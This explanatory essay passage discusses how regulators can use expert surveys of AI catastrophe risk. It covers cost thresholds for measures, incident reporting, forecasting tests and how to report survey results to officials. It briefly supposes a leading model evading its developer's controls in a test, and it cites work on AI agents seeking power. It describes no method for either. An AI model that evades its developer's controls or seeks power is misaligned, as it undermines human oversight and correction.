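In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how many of the 15 process rules on their list different governments had in place. They counted nine as fully in place in the EU, but only one, a national AI institute, in Britain and in the United States. California's law has since added some of the other rules for the developers it covers.

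Reporting duties can still miss important events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to argue that the EU duty has key limitations. It recommends that regulators interpret the duty according to its purpose, so that similar incidents are reported.

### What a flat survey can justify

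A measure is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a measure costs c and removes a share r of the risk, the measure is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above

c / (r × L)

The figures below are invented, with L set at 1,000.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
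| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Temporary safeguard | 5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Ban | 300 | 80% | 37.5% |

If experts' answers range from 1% to 60%, all of them support incident reporting, but only some support the ban. The temporary safeguard is justified at the AI researchers' mean of 9% and at 5.5%, the figure after the rough correction for the list of outcomes, but not at 1%. A flat survey can therefore support disclosure, monitoring, research and reversible safeguards, as long as they cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

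Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the true probability might be far below 0.5%. But incident reports would still help reduce fraud and ordinary failures. If those benefits outweigh the burden of reporting, regulators can justify the measure without assuming a minimum probability of catastrophe. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, that a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

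A ban requires much better evidence about the share of the risk it would remove. If developers in other countries carried on and the ban removed only 20% of the risk, its threshold would rise to 150%, so it could never be worthwhile. The Delphi study provides only weak evidence of how effective any measure would be. With "pragmatic mitigations", the mean for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, but the experts may have imagined different measures, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which ones would work.

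A flat survey can't show that AI is safe either, so an official who rejects all regulation because experts disagree has no more evidence of safety than the experts do. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure, under conditions like those the system will face. Even then, the tester would learn little about rare situations the tests left out.

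Some survey results are more useful to regulators than the probabilities. The Delphi panel assigned general-purpose AI developers, governments and standards bodies high responsibility for nearly all the risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, Brandt and Segal found that only 5% of the 350 foreign policy experts expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, although the experts disagreed on much else. Both results support spending more on regulators' expertise, whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

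### What a confident minority must supply

A minority that wants more or fewer measures than these should first describe a mechanism. Those who expect catastrophe could set it out as a series of steps, as in an analysis of a dam failure, with a probability for each. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, there is a 59% chance that all five happen. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should say which step would fail and why, and do this for each route to the catastrophe, since there may be several.

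*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that AI agents would seek power over people, and says that the high level of international concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. Confident optimists need a strong argument too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the case of the investor Marc Andreessen, who objects that claims about AI destroying humanity lack testable hypotheses. A claim that the danger is practically zero should also have testable consequences.

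Each side should therefore forecast an outcome that will be known soon and on which the two disagree. Suppose the pessimists give an 80% chance that a leading model will evade its developer's controls in a specified test within a year, and the optimists give 20%. If it does, the odds of the pessimists' view relative to the optimists' rise by a factor of four, and if it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. The two sides need to agree on the test in advance.

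Other people must also be able to inspect the evidence. If it is dangerous or commercially sensitive, a small group of outside reviewers could examine it in confidence and publish their conclusions. Experts outside the companies who hold a minority view may be unable to get the evidence they need, and a worried employee may not be allowed to share it. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections would help both. Regulators shouldn't count missing evidence against the minority view while companies are free to withhold it.

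If a minority provides all this, a regulator has good reason to include its scenario in plans, pay for the test it proposes and report its view separately, even if the minority is only two or three experts and hasn't shown that its probability is right.

### How to report a survey to officials

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so officials can't assume that two published figures measure the same thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a single probability of extinction can be informative when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Officials also need to know how the answers were distributed and how much they changed with the questions' wording. A report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers could contain the following:

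| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An "extremely bad" long-run impact on humanity, such as extinction |
| Time horizon | None |
| Assumptions | Machines will outperform people at every task; no policy specified |
| Respondents | 2,704 AI researchers, from a survey with a response rate of about 15% |
| Answers | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% of respondents gave 10% or more |
| Different wording | Mean 16.2% when a separate question asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment |
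| Basis | Personal judgment, with no comparable past cases |
| Confidence in the figure | Low |
| Effect of any policy | Not asked |

The report should also give each minority view separately, with its reasons, and state how many experts thought the evidence couldn't support a numerical estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends telling decision-makers whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. More research might settle a dispute about how often safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, but not one about how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of extinction, which is a question for elected politicians.

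If a survey compares policies, the report must describe the baseline precisely. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is harder for AI than for climate change. A country can cut its emissions or not, but companies make AI systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy. So "business as usual" already includes some safety work, and experts may disagree about how much.

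The main warnings should appear next to the headline figure. The Delphi study gives the number of risks above 10% in its abstract, but states in footnotes that 10% is not an objective threshold and that nobody assessed the chance of at least one catastrophe. An official who reads only the abstract could easily take 18 risks above 10% to mean that experts think some catastrophe is almost certain by 2030.
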